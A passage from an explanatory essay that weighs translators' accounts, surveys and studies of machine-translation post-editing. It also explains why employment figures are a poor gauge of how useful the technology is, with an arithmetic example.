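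The translators interviewed by the Financial Times describe much worse conditions, and they object to the work itself as well as the rate cuts. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, said thorough post-editing was two or three times harder than translating, for half the pay. Čermoch said the job had lost everything he loved about it. Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse post-editing, and less experienced people are taking their place. Its reporter had also heard that more companies are dropping post-editors altogether because they now find the raw output good enough. If this is common, it would be stronger evidence that machine translation is useful than any change in rates, but it is hearsay so far.

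The accounts disagree partly because the calmer ones are from 2023 and 2024 and the bleaker ones from 2026. They also cover different kinds of work. Barbara Leon, a legal translator in Spain, pointed out that ChatGPT would translate "trust" as *confianza*, the feeling, whereas the legal arrangement has 20 or 30 possible translations, depending on the document and each country's law. Courts may also require an expert to sign the translation, a protection that subtitles lack. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* describes a market splitting in this way, with lower-value work under threat while jobs in language technology remain fairly healthy.

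Neither group is a representative sample. The Financial Times interviews come from research for a book on how technology changes work, and the newspaper doesn't date the rate cuts, so it's unclear whether agencies made them after the switch to neural translation or after ChatGPT. Surveys cover more people, but their questions are often about the future. In a 2024 survey cited by Frey, over 75 percent of translators feared that generative AI would reduce their income, but this doesn't measure how much they had already lost.

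Translators also disagree with researchers about whether post-editing saves time. Many told Understanding AI that fixing machine output takes longer than translating from scratch. The six-language experiment of 2022 showed that such impressions can be wrong, but Rawson's complaint is mainly about effort, which the timing experiments did not measure. A commenter on the article wrote that the effort may increase as output improves, because post-editors have to concentrate harder to find the remaining errors.

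### Why employment is a poor clock for usefulness

The number of translators depends on how much text clients order as well as how long each word takes. If post-editing cuts both the time and the price per word by 40 percent, and clients respond by ordering 30 percent more text, the hours of work fall by 22 percent (0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78). If clients order twice as much, the hours rise by 20 percent, and if they order 67 percent more, the hours stay the same. Employment could therefore fall, rise or stay the same even if the system were equally useful in all three cases.

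Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues write in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) that technology can raise employment when lower prices lead customers to buy much more. Lommel says that many clients use the discount on post-editing to translate more text. CSA estimates that worldwide revenue from language services grew by 23 percent after inflation between 2012 and 2022. Frey's figures for the US industry rise by only 10 percent, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Consumer prices rose more than that over the same years, so unless the figures already allow for inflation, the US industry shrank.

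Demand for translators can also fall for reasons that have little to do with translation quality. The same commenter on the Understanding AI article predicts that people will use chatbots to write directly in a foreign language, or correct machine output themselves. These texts would never reach a translator, and no statistic would record the lost orders.

Translators' rates can fall long before the number of jobs does. An agency can quickly change what it pays per word, and official counts still include translators who accept half the old rate or lose half their clients. People who have trained for years and have few other ways to use their languages may accept a large loss of income before they leave the profession. A possible example in the US series is the period from 2011 to 2015, when median pay was flat while the number of jobs continued to rise slowly.

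Buyers also act on the quality they expect, which may differ from the quality they get. An agency that believes a vendor's claims can cut the rates it pays translators before the system saves any time. The OECD reports that language professionals think clients generally overestimate machine output and underestimate the time and skill needed to correct it. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that when an agency treats the machine's version as mostly complete, the translator's job is reduced to "fixing" it, which helps to justify the new terms.
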